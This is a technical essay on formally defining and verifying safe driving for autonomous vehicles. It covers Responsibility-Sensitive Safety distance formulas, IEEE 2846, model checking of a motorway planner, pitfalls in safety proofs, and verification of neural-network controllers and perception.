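The Uber system already had a class for unknown obstacles, but it assumed that they stand still. A cautious model would assume instead that they can move in any direction, up to some speed. The woman entered the lane next to the car's lane 3.9 seconds before impact. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so an unknown object moving at 2 metres per second could cross it in about two seconds. On that assumption, the system would have treated her as a threat while the car was still 74 metres away. But the same assumption applies to every dustbin at the kerb, and a car that brakes for all of them is unusable and may get hit from behind.

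An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into small cells and records which ones contain something, without classifying the objects. It is still a formal model because each cell has an exact meaning, and it can support the rule that the car must never enter occupied space. But in Tempe, the system had located the woman and failed to predict where she was going. A grid that didn't record movement would have shown occupied cells in the next lane until she had almost reached the car's lane. Adding a velocity to each cell would address this, but the grid still could not express that Car 1 is signalling or has priority. A builder could use the grid to avoid collisions and named objects to follow traffic rules.

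Narrowing the operational design domain limits what a car is likely to meet, but it does not control who walks onto the road. The Tempe car was already on a mapped 11-mile loop that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB's investigators that they occasionally saw people walking across the road away from pedestrian crossings. A lower speed limit leaves more time to correct a mistake. Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 miles per hour.

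The car could also try to recognise unfamiliar scenes and slow down in them. The Tempe data contained a usable warning: the system repeatedly switched an object's classification between "vehicle" and "other", a sign that it could not classify the object reliably. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip because nothing met its criteria for one. A monitor for unstable classifications might have caught this case, but it would not catch a car transporter that perception steadily and confidently reports as several ordinary cars.

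## Defining safe driving over a scene

Even a scene model that records every road user correctly can't show whether the scene is safe until people define "safe" in terms of the model's positions, speeds and relations. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it, and came from Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

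They start by giving up on the most obvious definition. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot rule out every collision, because the cars on either side could steer into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked. RSS therefore requires that a car never causes a collision. Its model is the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues break this duty down into five rules:

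1. Keep far enough back to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

### The safe distance

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. It has to be large enough for the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. Four assumptions describe that case. The car behind takes a time t to respond, accelerates at up to c in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at a or less. If the car behind is travelling at speed v and the car in front at speed w, the minimum distance is

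d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/2b − w²/2a

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, t is half a second, c is 2 metres per second squared and a is 8. The car behind covers 15.25 metres before it responds and reaches 31 metres per second. If it then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared, it needs at most another 120 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56 metres, so the minimum distance is about 79 metres. If the car behind brakes at no less than 6, its longest braking distance falls to 80 metres and the minimum distance to about 39.

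The second result is 5 metres more than the earlier 34-metre gap, which assumed that the car would hold its speed during the response time. Other plausible assumptions move the result much further:

| Response time (s) | Braking of the car behind (m/s²) | Hardest braking of the car in front (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 39 |
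| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 6 | Unlimited | 95 |

The last row treats the car in front as if it could stop instantly. The 0.3 seconds comes from example values in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo's (2022) introduction to the theory, which interprets b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. On that reading, part of the difference between 39 and 79 metres comes from choosing a gentler ride. Although the formula is exact, its result depends largely on the values people choose to put into it.

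### Why compliant cars do not collide

A minimum distance is only useful with a rule for what the car must do when the distance becomes too short. RSS calls such a situation dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the car behind may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below c. It must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the distance is still too short, it must not set off.

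Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Before setting off, the car has not hit anything, and the rule allows it to set off only at a safe distance. Suppose the distance is safe at any later moment. It would have to shrink to the minimum before a collision could happen. At that point the car begins the proper response, and the formula guarantees enough room to complete it without a collision. The car ends the response either at a safe distance or at a standstill, so the same reasoning can be repeated for a journey of any length.

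This is a strong result, because a check on the present scene replaces a prediction of the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* later formalised the lengthwise part of RSS in a theorem prover and also proved that no collision occurs. But the proof needs several assumptions:

- The car in front never brakes harder than a and never reverses.
- The car behind always responds within t and always achieves at least b.
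- The positions and speeds in the scene model are correct.
- The guaranteed braking b is lower than a.

A builder could easily violate the last assumption. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared is doing 30 metres per second behind a lorry that is doing 20 and can brake at only 4. Ignoring the response time, the formula gives a minimum distance of 6.25 metres. If both vehicles start braking at the same moment, however, the car would gain 12.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds matched, so at the minimum distance it hits the lorry while both are still moving. The formula compares only the stopping points, which is enough when b is lower than a. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns that subtle modelling errors can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe.

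On roads with several lanes, cars also need a safe sideways distance, which RSS derives in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The car works out its proper response to each of the other cars separately and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties so that these limits never conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with braking for the car in front.

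These rules determine each car's duties when Car 1 cuts in. While Car 1 is in the left lane, 20 metres ahead, it is too close lengthwise, but the sideways distance keeps the situation safe. Car 1 removes that protection when it starts to move across, so it has the duty to stop moving sideways. The self-driving car is going straight and has no basic duty to brake.

If Car 1 moves across anyway, the fifth rule applies. The self-driving car must take evasive action if that would restore a safe situation without breaching its duties to others. Braking at 6 metres per second squared is enough if Car 1 holds its speed. After 0.6 seconds the self-driving car has slowed to 26.4 metres per second. It now needs a distance of 19.8 metres and has 21.1. The required distance falls quickly because the self-driving car, which is behind, is now slower than Car 1.

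RSS does not depend on how a planner works. Engineers can also apply it to an end-to-end system if they measure positions and speeds separately, so both sides of the dispute can use a definition of safety over a scene model.

### What IEEE 2846 standardises

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters because these values determine what each driver may assume about the others. The engineers' association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022 and has since amended it (IEEE 2022). The standard covers part of this task by specifying which assumptions about other road users developers must consider when they build a "safety-related model", a category that includes motion planners and checkers as well as formulas like the one above.

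The draft that IEEE (2022) presented that January covers seven basic scenarios, such as following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian who is crossing, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities that need a limit. When the car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. The draft gives this maximum a symbol but no value, so a developer can comply by assuming 8 metres per second squared and keeping a 39-metre gap, or by assuming 10 and keeping 50 metres.

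At the time, IEEE knew of only two such numbers in regulation. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. According to IEEE, the 2025 amendment to the standard came out of a project to add scenarios and road users. The scope statement on the responsible working group's IEEE page (*WG*) says that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard makes the assumptions behind a proof easier to inspect, but the builder still has to defend the values chosen for them.

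### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Some traffic rules, such as the duty to drop back after a cut-in, apply to a sequence of scenes. Temporal logic can express them because it adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. A rule for cut-ins might read

G (cut-in → F[0,3] gap ≥ d)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,3] means "at some moment within the next three seconds". The rule therefore requires the car to restore the minimum distance d within three seconds of every cut-in.

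A program can check a recorded or simulated drive against this formula. Suppose Car 1 cuts in 20 metres ahead of the self-driving car, with both travelling at 30 metres per second. If the self-driving car slows at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches the minimum distance after about 2.8 seconds, and the drive passes. If it slows at half that rate, the gap after three seconds is 22 metres but the minimum is 31, so the drive fails.

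Precise notation does not ensure that the rule is the right one. A car could satisfy this rule by reaching the minimum distance for an instant and then closing the gap again. To prevent that, the rule would have to require the car to keep its distance for some time. The three-second limit is also a choice. Until the car reaches the minimum distance, the formula allows it to do anything within that limit, including hitting Car 1, so a separate rule has to forbid collisions.

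Logic can also represent what drivers must and may do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion, so nobody can use logic to derive further consequences from them. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which separates a duty to avoid aggressive driving from a permission to drive assertively. The restatement can help find contradictory duties, but it deliberately leaves out the equations, so we cannot use it to calculate the 39 metres.

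### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that another road user could occupy within a time limit, given bounds on how that road user can move. A planned path is safe under this definition if the car never enters a place that another road user could occupy at the same moment.

Car 1, from the earlier example, is 20 metres ahead and can change lane at any time. If it can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 8, then after two seconds its rear bumper could be anywhere from 64 to 84 metres ahead of where the self-driving car's front bumper is now. A self-driving car that holds 30 metres per second will have covered 60 metres by then, so it is still clear. After three seconds, it will have covered 90 metres, but Car 1's rear bumper could be as little as 74 metres ahead of the same starting point. Holding speed is therefore safe for two seconds but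 not for three. A builder who checks only the first two seconds would miss the danger, unless they also require every plan to end in a state from which the car could stop safely.

RSS uses similar sets where there are no lanes, as in a car park. It bounds how quickly a vehicle can change its speed and the curvature of its path, then compares the paths that two vehicles could take. The calculation may use a larger set than the true one if that is easier to compute, which keeps the result safe but makes the car more cautious.

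The bounds are hard to choose for pedestrians. The studies that IEEE collected include an average walking speed of 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 for a jaywalker, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running. At those speeds, a pedestrian would cover about 3, 9 and 25 metres in two seconds. A car that allowed for the fastest speed would have to stay away from almost every occupied pavement.

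The RSS paper contains an arithmetic error in its application to pedestrians. It assumes that a pedestrian accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a half-second response time, then brakes at the same rate. For someone standing still, this correctly gives a zone of 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives roughly 15 metres, but the correct result is about 5. The error doesn't affect the definition, but a developer who copied the figure would make the car allow for a zone about three times as long as the assumptions require.

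### Blame and harm

The most serious criticism of RSS is that it defines safety by who is to blame. In one of its examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision, even though the pedestrian is injured.

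Under RSS, a car can be at fault for hitting someone who lacks priority. In Tempe, the woman was already on the road and the car had room to stop, so the rule about right of way, applied to the true scene, would have required the car to brake. The fifth rule also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. Hasuo adds that nobody can promise zero accidents while other drivers break the rules, and that a clear boundary of responsibility would protect manufacturers from unpredictable liability. Such a boundary is a reasonable aim for liability law, and a company like Mobileye has an obvious interest in it, but a car that stays within it has not been shown to hurt few people. A self-driving car that brakes sharply after every cut-in might get hit from behind more often than a human driver, and the following driver would be at fault under RSS each time, so the builder still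 needs an accident rate that counts every collision.

The division into safe and dangerous also ignores how bad a collision would be. With the values that give 39 metres, in the worst case, a car that starts 38 metres behind another hits it at about 13 km/h, after the front car has stopped. A car that starts 20 metres behind hits after three seconds, while travelling 36 km/h faster than the car in front. RSS classes both distances as dangerous and requires the same braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that whether a departure from the intended behaviour is hazardous depends on its size, its duration and the scenario. Missing an obstacle for a single sensor frame may do no harm if the car can brake harder afterwards, while missing it for several seconds may cause a crash.

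Recent work on testing treats RSS as one standard of blame among several. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters and then judges whether the threatened vehicle could have avoided the crash. It replays the attacking vehicle's movement exactly and has a reference model control the other vehicle's braking. If the reference model avoids the collision, a careful driver could have avoided it too. The paper mainly uses a model based on a UN standard for competent and careful drivers, partly because its braking increases gradually with the risk, which is closer to how people brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. It also uses RSS and a third model to check whether the verdict depends on the choice of reference model.

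### Putting reasonable care into numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the legal meaning of "careful" follows social norms, changes over time and becomes clearer only as courts decide cases. RSS replaces this standard with a fixed calculation. With the values above, Car 1's cut-in counts as reckless if it leaves a gap of 38 metres and acceptable if it leaves 40. A court might also consider whether Car 1 signalled, which the distance formula omits.

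They reply that a machine needs some interpretation of the law, and that an explicit one allows regulators to discuss the numbers before an accident. This argument is persuasive for following distances, where the law's purpose is clear and the quantities are measurable, but weaker for words such as "recklessly". Hasuo proves that the proper response avoids a collision on a single-lane road, but offers only an informal argument that it satisfies the five rules, because the rules have no formal definition. IEEE 2846 has a similar difficulty with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The draft defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but people can still disagree about what is credible.

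### People the car cannot see

A proof that covers only the visible scene does little to protect a child behind a parked van, so RSS also makes assumptions about hidden road users. It lets the car assume limits on their speed, and these limits vary with the place and with who has priority. Under the strictest assumption, that every hidden place contains someone moving as fast as possible, a car could never leave a side street, because a building might always hide a vehicle travelling fast enough to hit it.

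Suppose a child could appear from behind the van 12 metres ahead. With a half-second response, the same allowance for acceleration, and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs just under 12 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 26 metres from 50 km/h. If the car has to allow for the child, it must slow to 30 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly enter its path, which would allow 50 km/h. The proof is valid under either assumption, so the child's safety depends on which one the builder or regulator chooses.

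Hidden vehicles can also make it unclear who is to blame for a crash. For example, Car 2 might swerve at the last moment to avoid a stationary car that it had hidden from the self-driving car behind it. The self-driving car kept a safe distance from Car 2, but it cannot stop in time and has no room to swerve. It is not responsible, because RSS lets it assume that Car 2 was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. Car 2 drove badly but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a crash. They prove that it could not happen if every road user followed the rules, but this guarantee does not hold on roads where some people break them.

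### Caution and traffic flow

Worst-case reasoning can make a car unusable, as the case of the hidden stationary car shows. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared would need a gap of 45 metres to stop in time, even with no response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as impractical because motorway drivers commonly keep much less. But their own formula requires 79 metres if the car behind can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared. By the same standard, RSS is practical on a busy motorway only with fairly optimistic assumptions about braking.

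A longer minimum distance reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long, travels at 30 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane can carry about 2,480 cars an hour when that distance is 39 metres, but only 1,290 when it is 79 metres. In mixed traffic, human drivers would also move into the longer gaps, and the self-driving car would have to drop back each time.

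RSS limits this problem by allowing a car to make others slow down. A self-driving car may change lanes if the driver behind can still respond properly, which is how people merge in dense traffic. Better brakes and faster responses shorten the required distance further, and the parameter values can change with the road surface.

Some designs can increase the minimum distance instead. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that hand some driving functions to outside services. If waiting for such a service adds a tenth of a second to the response time, the 39-metre minimum grows by about 4 metres.

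## Proving before release that a planner drives safely

Given a formula for the minimum distance, the builder still has to show that the planner keeps that distance in every scene the model allows. How far formal verification can show this depends on whether the planner is a hand-written program, a neural network that works from a scene model, or a network that works from camera images.

### Model checking

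Model checking is a search through everything a system could do. Engineers first describe the system as a transition system, which has three parts:

- variables for the state, such as each car's lane, position and speed
- a formula for the states in which a drive can begin
- a formula for which states can follow which, one step later

They then write a condition that should hold in every state the system can reach. The model checker tries either to prove that the condition always holds or to find a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a state where it fails.

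Suppose the safety condition is that the gap to the car ahead never falls below zero. Car 1 cuts in 20 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A faulty planner holds its speed. The gap falls to 16 metres after one second, 4 metres after two and minus 16 metres after three, so these three steps are a counterexample to the claim that the planner meets the condition.

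In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied this method to a motorway planner that Bosch was developing with Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. Programmers had written the planner in C++, so there was code to analyse. The researchers checked the more than 1,000 lines that decide when to move to a faster lane.

Their software translates the code into a transition system automatically, so they could recheck the planner whenever the developers changed it. They combined the transition system with a model of traffic on three straight lanes, in which each step lasts one second. In every step, each other car chooses a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 metres per second squared. It may also signal, change lane or abandon a lane change halfway. The planner then receives the resulting positions and speeds and makes its decision, and the self-driving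 car moves accordingly.

With four other cars, there are 50,625 combinations of accelerations in a single step and more than 10²⁸ over six steps, not counting lane changes. The model checker, nuXmv, represents the whole problem as a set of formulas and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy them. The solver can rule out huge numbers of combinations together instead of trying them one at a time.

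### The hidden car and the double merge

The condition in the Bosch study was that the self-driving car never runs into a car in front of it. The search found two ways to violate this condition.

In the first, the self-driving car follows a car that is leaving the lane and speeding up. Another car, farther ahead in the same lane, brakes hard. The planner tracks only the nearest car ahead in each lane, and the departing car still counts as the nearest because it is partly in the lane. The self-driving car therefore accelerates and hits the braking car.

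This is a fault in the scene model as much as in the planner. Perception could have located the braking car perfectly, but the planner's input had no place for it. Adding a second car to the input would not solve the problem, because two cars could then pull out in front of a third. König and colleagues point out that any fixed number of cars has the same problem, and that the planner needs to keep enough distance to stop in the worst case.

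The second fault occurs only when two cars head for the same lane. The self-driving car decides to move from an outer lane into a free space in the middle lane, and signals for two seconds before moving. Meanwhile, a car in the other outer lane starts moving into the same space. The planner checks only the neighbouring lane, so it carries on and the cars collide. The other driver might share the blame, but a planner that looked one lane farther or could cancel the manoeuvre more easily would avoid the crash.

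König and colleagues confirmed both cases by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. They say ordinary testing would also have found these faults, but with much more effort.

### Finding a fault and proving there is none

The team ran nuXmv in two modes. A bounded search looks for a collision within a limited number of steps, so it can find a fault but cannot prove that none exists. An unbounded search can produce a proof, but it has to account for drives of any length, as the induction behind RSS does. That makes it much slower:

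| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | No result reported |

These are average times for finding a collision, because the planner being timed still contained faults. The 5.7-day figure comes from a single run. The averages also leave out runs that the team had to abort, and some unbounded searches with three or four cars had gone on for days or weeks. Small changes to the planner or the traffic model could double or triple the time. However, adding more than two other cars never revealed a new kind of fault.

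The team obtained a proof for a simplified planner of about 100 lines after correcting both faults in it. They did not report a proof for the planner that Bosch and Cariad were developing.

A learned planner would be even harder to verify. In principle, someone could write a neural network as C++ code and feed it to the same software, but König and colleagues judge this infeasible at present for most AI-based planners because of the running time and numerical instability. Even the hand-written code they checked was fairly simple in that it contained no loops.

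### A traffic model that errs towards danger

Such a proof covers only the traffic in the model, which never exactly matches real traffic. If real drivers do something that the model leaves out, the proof may miss a collision. If the model includes something that real drivers never do, the worst result is a false alarm, which engineers can detect by replaying the counterexample in a detailed simulator. König and colleagues therefore argue that a model meant for proofs should overestimate danger. A model meant only for finding real faults should underestimate it, and no simplified model can serve both purposes perfectly.

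The model overestimates danger in some ways, for example by allowing much rougher lane changes than drivers usually make. It underestimates danger in others, because it assumes perfect perception and exact control of the car. It also excludes any traffic in which a car could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 metres per second squared. That exclusion would no longer be justified on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared.

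The one-second steps are another simplification. In the earlier counterexample, the gap went from 4 metres to minus 16 in one step. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the self-driving car has passed through Car 1 and is 7 metres in front of it. A test that checked for overlap only at the end of each step would miss the crash. König and colleagues leave open how short the steps must be for a proof, and what their proofs about the model establish for a real car.

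### How a faulty design can pass

Research at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows that a reasonable assumption can easily spoil a proof. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) study a safety controller that takes acceleration requests from any planner, learned or programmed, and brakes instead when a request is dangerous.

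In one example, a car is standing 1 metre from an obstacle and the planner requests an acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. Once a second, the controller checks only whether the car could go past the obstacle before the next check if it accelerated at the maximum of 2 metres per second squared. The car would cover exactly 1 metre, so the controller accepts the request. A second later, the car has moved 90 centimetres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. To stop in the remaining 10 centimetres, it would have to brake at more than 16 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary brakes can achieve.

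The researchers could nevertheless prove that this controller never hits an obstacle, because their model assumed that obstacles are always far enough away for the car to stop by braking at 3 metres per second squared. This assumption seems fair when an obstacle first appears, since no controller can cope with one right in front of the bumper, but the model applied it afresh at every step. At 1.8 metres per second the car needs 54 centimetres to stop, so the model ruled out an obstacle 10 centimetres away and moved it to a safe distance.

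To prevent this, Selvaraj and colleagues require proof that the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle. The faulty controller fails this requirement, but a corrected version meets it. The corrected version would have let the car set off only with at least 1.67 metres free.

A second mistake is to make assumptions that leave the controller irrelevant to the proof. The model might also assume that the planner never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther in one step than its braking distance. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this already rules out a collision, so the proof succeeds whatever the controller does. Engineers can detect the mistake by deleting the controller from the model and checking whether the proof still succeeds. The mistake would be particularly serious with a learned planner, because engineers may not have shown that the network meets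 the assumption.

In the Chalmers thesis that includes this work, Selvaraj describes a trade-off between models that leave out too much detail, which produce false alarms, and models with too many restrictions, which can make a proof meaningless. Selvaraj also proves that a controller never lets the car exceed a chosen speed at or beyond a critical point, but acknowledges assuming without proof that this prevents a collision.

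### Bounding the output of a neural network

To verify a neural network F, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set A of acceptable outputs, then try to prove that F(x) lies in A for every x in X. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines verification this way.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how such a proof works. Each neuron here does a small calculation and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network receives the gap x to Car 1, in metres, when both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. It returns an acceleration a:

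h₁ = max(0, x − 20)

h₂ = max(0, x − 24)

a = −3 + 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂

Suppose the car must slow down at every gap from 20 to 34 metres. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0 and 14 and h₂ between 0 and 10. The simplest method combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives −3 + 7 − 0 = 4. The network therefore never returns more than 4 metres per second squared, but this bound is too loose to show that the car slows down. The two extremes cannot occur together, because h₁ is 14 only when the gap is 34 metres, and h₂ is then 10.

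Splitting the range at 24 metres solves the problem. Below 24, h₂ is zero and a rises from −3 to −1. Above 24, the outputs of the two neurons grow at the same rate, so a stays at −1. The car therefore slows at 1 metre per second squared or more at every gap in the range, including gaps that nobody tested.

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so this method quickly becomes impractical. Tools for larger networks enclose each neuron's output between simple upper and lower bounds, and split the range only where the result is too loose. An annual competition compares the tools' speed and scalability. The organisers run every tool on standard hardware, with networks and requirements in common formats (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

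A scene model makes the problem easier partly because it has fewer inputs. Four road users with ten values each amount to 40 numbers, while even a tiny colour image of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056. The numbers in a scene model also have meanings, so an engineer can specify "every gap from 20 to 34 metres" in one line, whereas nobody has a formula for every image that shows a car at those distances. Still, dividing the range of each of the 40 variables into ten parts would produce 10⁴⁰ combinations, so a tool has to split ranges selectively.

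### From one output to a whole drive

The two-neuron planner can crash even though it meets its requirement. Suppose Car 1 is 20 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². As the gap shrinks below 20 metres, both neurons stay at zero and the planner brakes at 3 m/s². The self-driving car hits Car 1 after 2.8 seconds, at a relative speed of 51 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² from the start would have prevented the crash, with just over a metre to spare. The proof is correct, but it covers each output separately, not the sequence of scenes that the outputs lead to.

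*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) is one of the most complete attempts to close this gap for a learned planner. The planner is a neural network for motorway driving that receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars, including its own. It scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring one.

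Prebet and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish a rule much like the one in RSS, that a planner will never hit the car in front if it always leaves its own car able to stop behind it. Their version lets the response time and braking force vary during the drive. They then turned the rule into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and used a second tool to check whether the network met that condition in every scene the rule covers. The two-neuron planner would fail such a check, because braking at 3 metres per second squared from a gap of 20 metres does not leave enough room.

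The trained network also failed. The analysis took 3.6 hours, and the researchers list 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic and 3,593 in a harsher setting, presumably one in which the car ahead brakes. These numbers come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The method could prove a network safe, but a second, improved network also behaved unsafely in some scenes.

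The search also exposed a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator. Braking always slows a moving car in the specification, but in the simulator's default configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore speed up, because its new target would be 15. The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with that simulator, so Prebet and colleagues had to train new ones whose actions matched the specification.

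Even a successful proof would have covered only a small part of motorway driving. The model describes one car following another in a single lane, with exact positions and speeds, and does not include cars cutting in from the next lane. For the network check, Prebet and colleagues also assumed that each car was moving more slowly than the one ahead.

### Steering from camera images

Verifying an end-to-end system requires a different way of describing the inputs. A common choice is to take an image and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. *Testing Between the Test Cases* explains that this does not work for fog or darkness, because a set of images large enough to include the same view at night would also contain countless images that no camera could produce.

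Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, who wrote the paper, reduced the problem to a single number. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear)

When s is 0 the image is clear, when s is 1 the fog is at full strength, and values in between give a mixture. The researchers modeled night and low sun the same way. The verifier then had to bound the steering over a range of s instead of over thousands of separate pixels. The researchers cut the range into 16 pieces, bounded the steering over each piece and took the worst result.

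They trained four small networks, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from all four conditions. The largest network had about 100,000 neurons. Each network steered using images from one camera, while a conventional controller kept the car at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h).

They based the acceptable steering error on the car's room in the lane, which was 67 centimetres on each side. At that speed, a steering error of 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds would move the car that far. They fitted the 1.85 seconds to simulated laps on the highway and reused it on the main road. A network passed if a disturbance could not shift its steering by more than 0.84 degrees on average along the route, even if the fog's strength varied from place to place. On the main road, one such calculation covered 133 positions and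 took a few minutes.

The verification verdicts matched the simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where there was no disturbance to measure. In the other two, a network kept its lane in fog and at night but failed verification. The verifier had found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from position to position, that would push the average over the limit. No simulated lap included such a pattern, so verification was a stricter test than the simulation.

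The averaging is a serious weakness. If a network steered 5 degrees wrong at one of the 133 positions, the average would change by only 0.04 degrees. By the researchers' formula, holding that error for 1.85 seconds would move the car about 4 metres sideways. They first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

Two results on the main road suggest that the average misses real failures. The network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At the full strength used in those laps, its average error was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. It failed verification because the average exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, which the paper treats as a sign that verification can find failures between test cases. But errors at intermediate strengths do not explain why the car left its lane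 at full strength. More likely, the average hid large local errors, or the images recorded along the route did not represent what the camera showed once the car had drifted.

The proof therefore covers average steering over a set of blended images, and the evidence linking that average to staying in the lane comes from simulated laps. The proof measures how far a disturbance moves the steering from the network's own choice in clear weather, so it would not reveal an error in that choice. The blends between clear and full fog are not renderings of thinner fog, and the researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it with random elements that two images cannot capture. The networks did not control speed, so the verification does not cover braking for Car 2 or making room for Car 1.

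## Whether the scene model matches the road

The proofs about planners that work from a scene model assumed exact positions and speeds. On the road, a perception system supplies those values, usually with a neural network. A proof that the planner always keeps a gap of 34 metres therefore applies to the real gap only if the builder can also support a claim about the accuracy of perception. People can read the scene model that the planner receives, but not the network that produces much of it.

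### A bound on the chance of harm

Call a perception error dangerous if it takes the scene model outside what the planner's proof allows for. If the proof tolerates a measured gap that is up to a metre too long, an error of half a metre is harmless and a missed car is dangerous. So is a wrong classification that leads to a wrong forecast, as in Tempe. Every harmful encounter either involves a dangerous error or does not, so

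P(harm) ≤ P(dangerous perception error) + P(harm when perception is adequate)

If the brakes perform as assumed, a complete proof about the planner can reduce the second term to zero for the kind of collision it covers, but it doesn't change the first term. Suppose the car has ten encounters an hour in which it must respond to another road user, and perception makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 encounters. That is one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, however good the planner is.

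These figures and the earlier budget of 4 severe injuries per billion hours from rear-end collisions are invented, but they show roughly how reliable perception would have to be. If every dangerous error led to such an injury, perception could make at most one dangerous error in 2.5 billion encounters.

The true rate of harm is lower than the bound, because Car 2 may not brake while perception fails to detect it. The builder needs evidence to claim a lower rate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima break the crash rate for one kind of scenario into three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the car is to behave dangerously in it, and how likely that behaviour is to end in a crash. They set the last factor to 1, because a tight estimate is difficult to establish.

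### What a measured error rate covers

Could someone prove the claim about perception too? Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as a contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i, A is the set of assumptions about the input, and G is the guarantee about the output. In the motorway example, A might require daylight and an unobstructed vehicle within 100 metres, and G might require the system to report that vehicle's distance to within a metre. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose for this purpose. Engineers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

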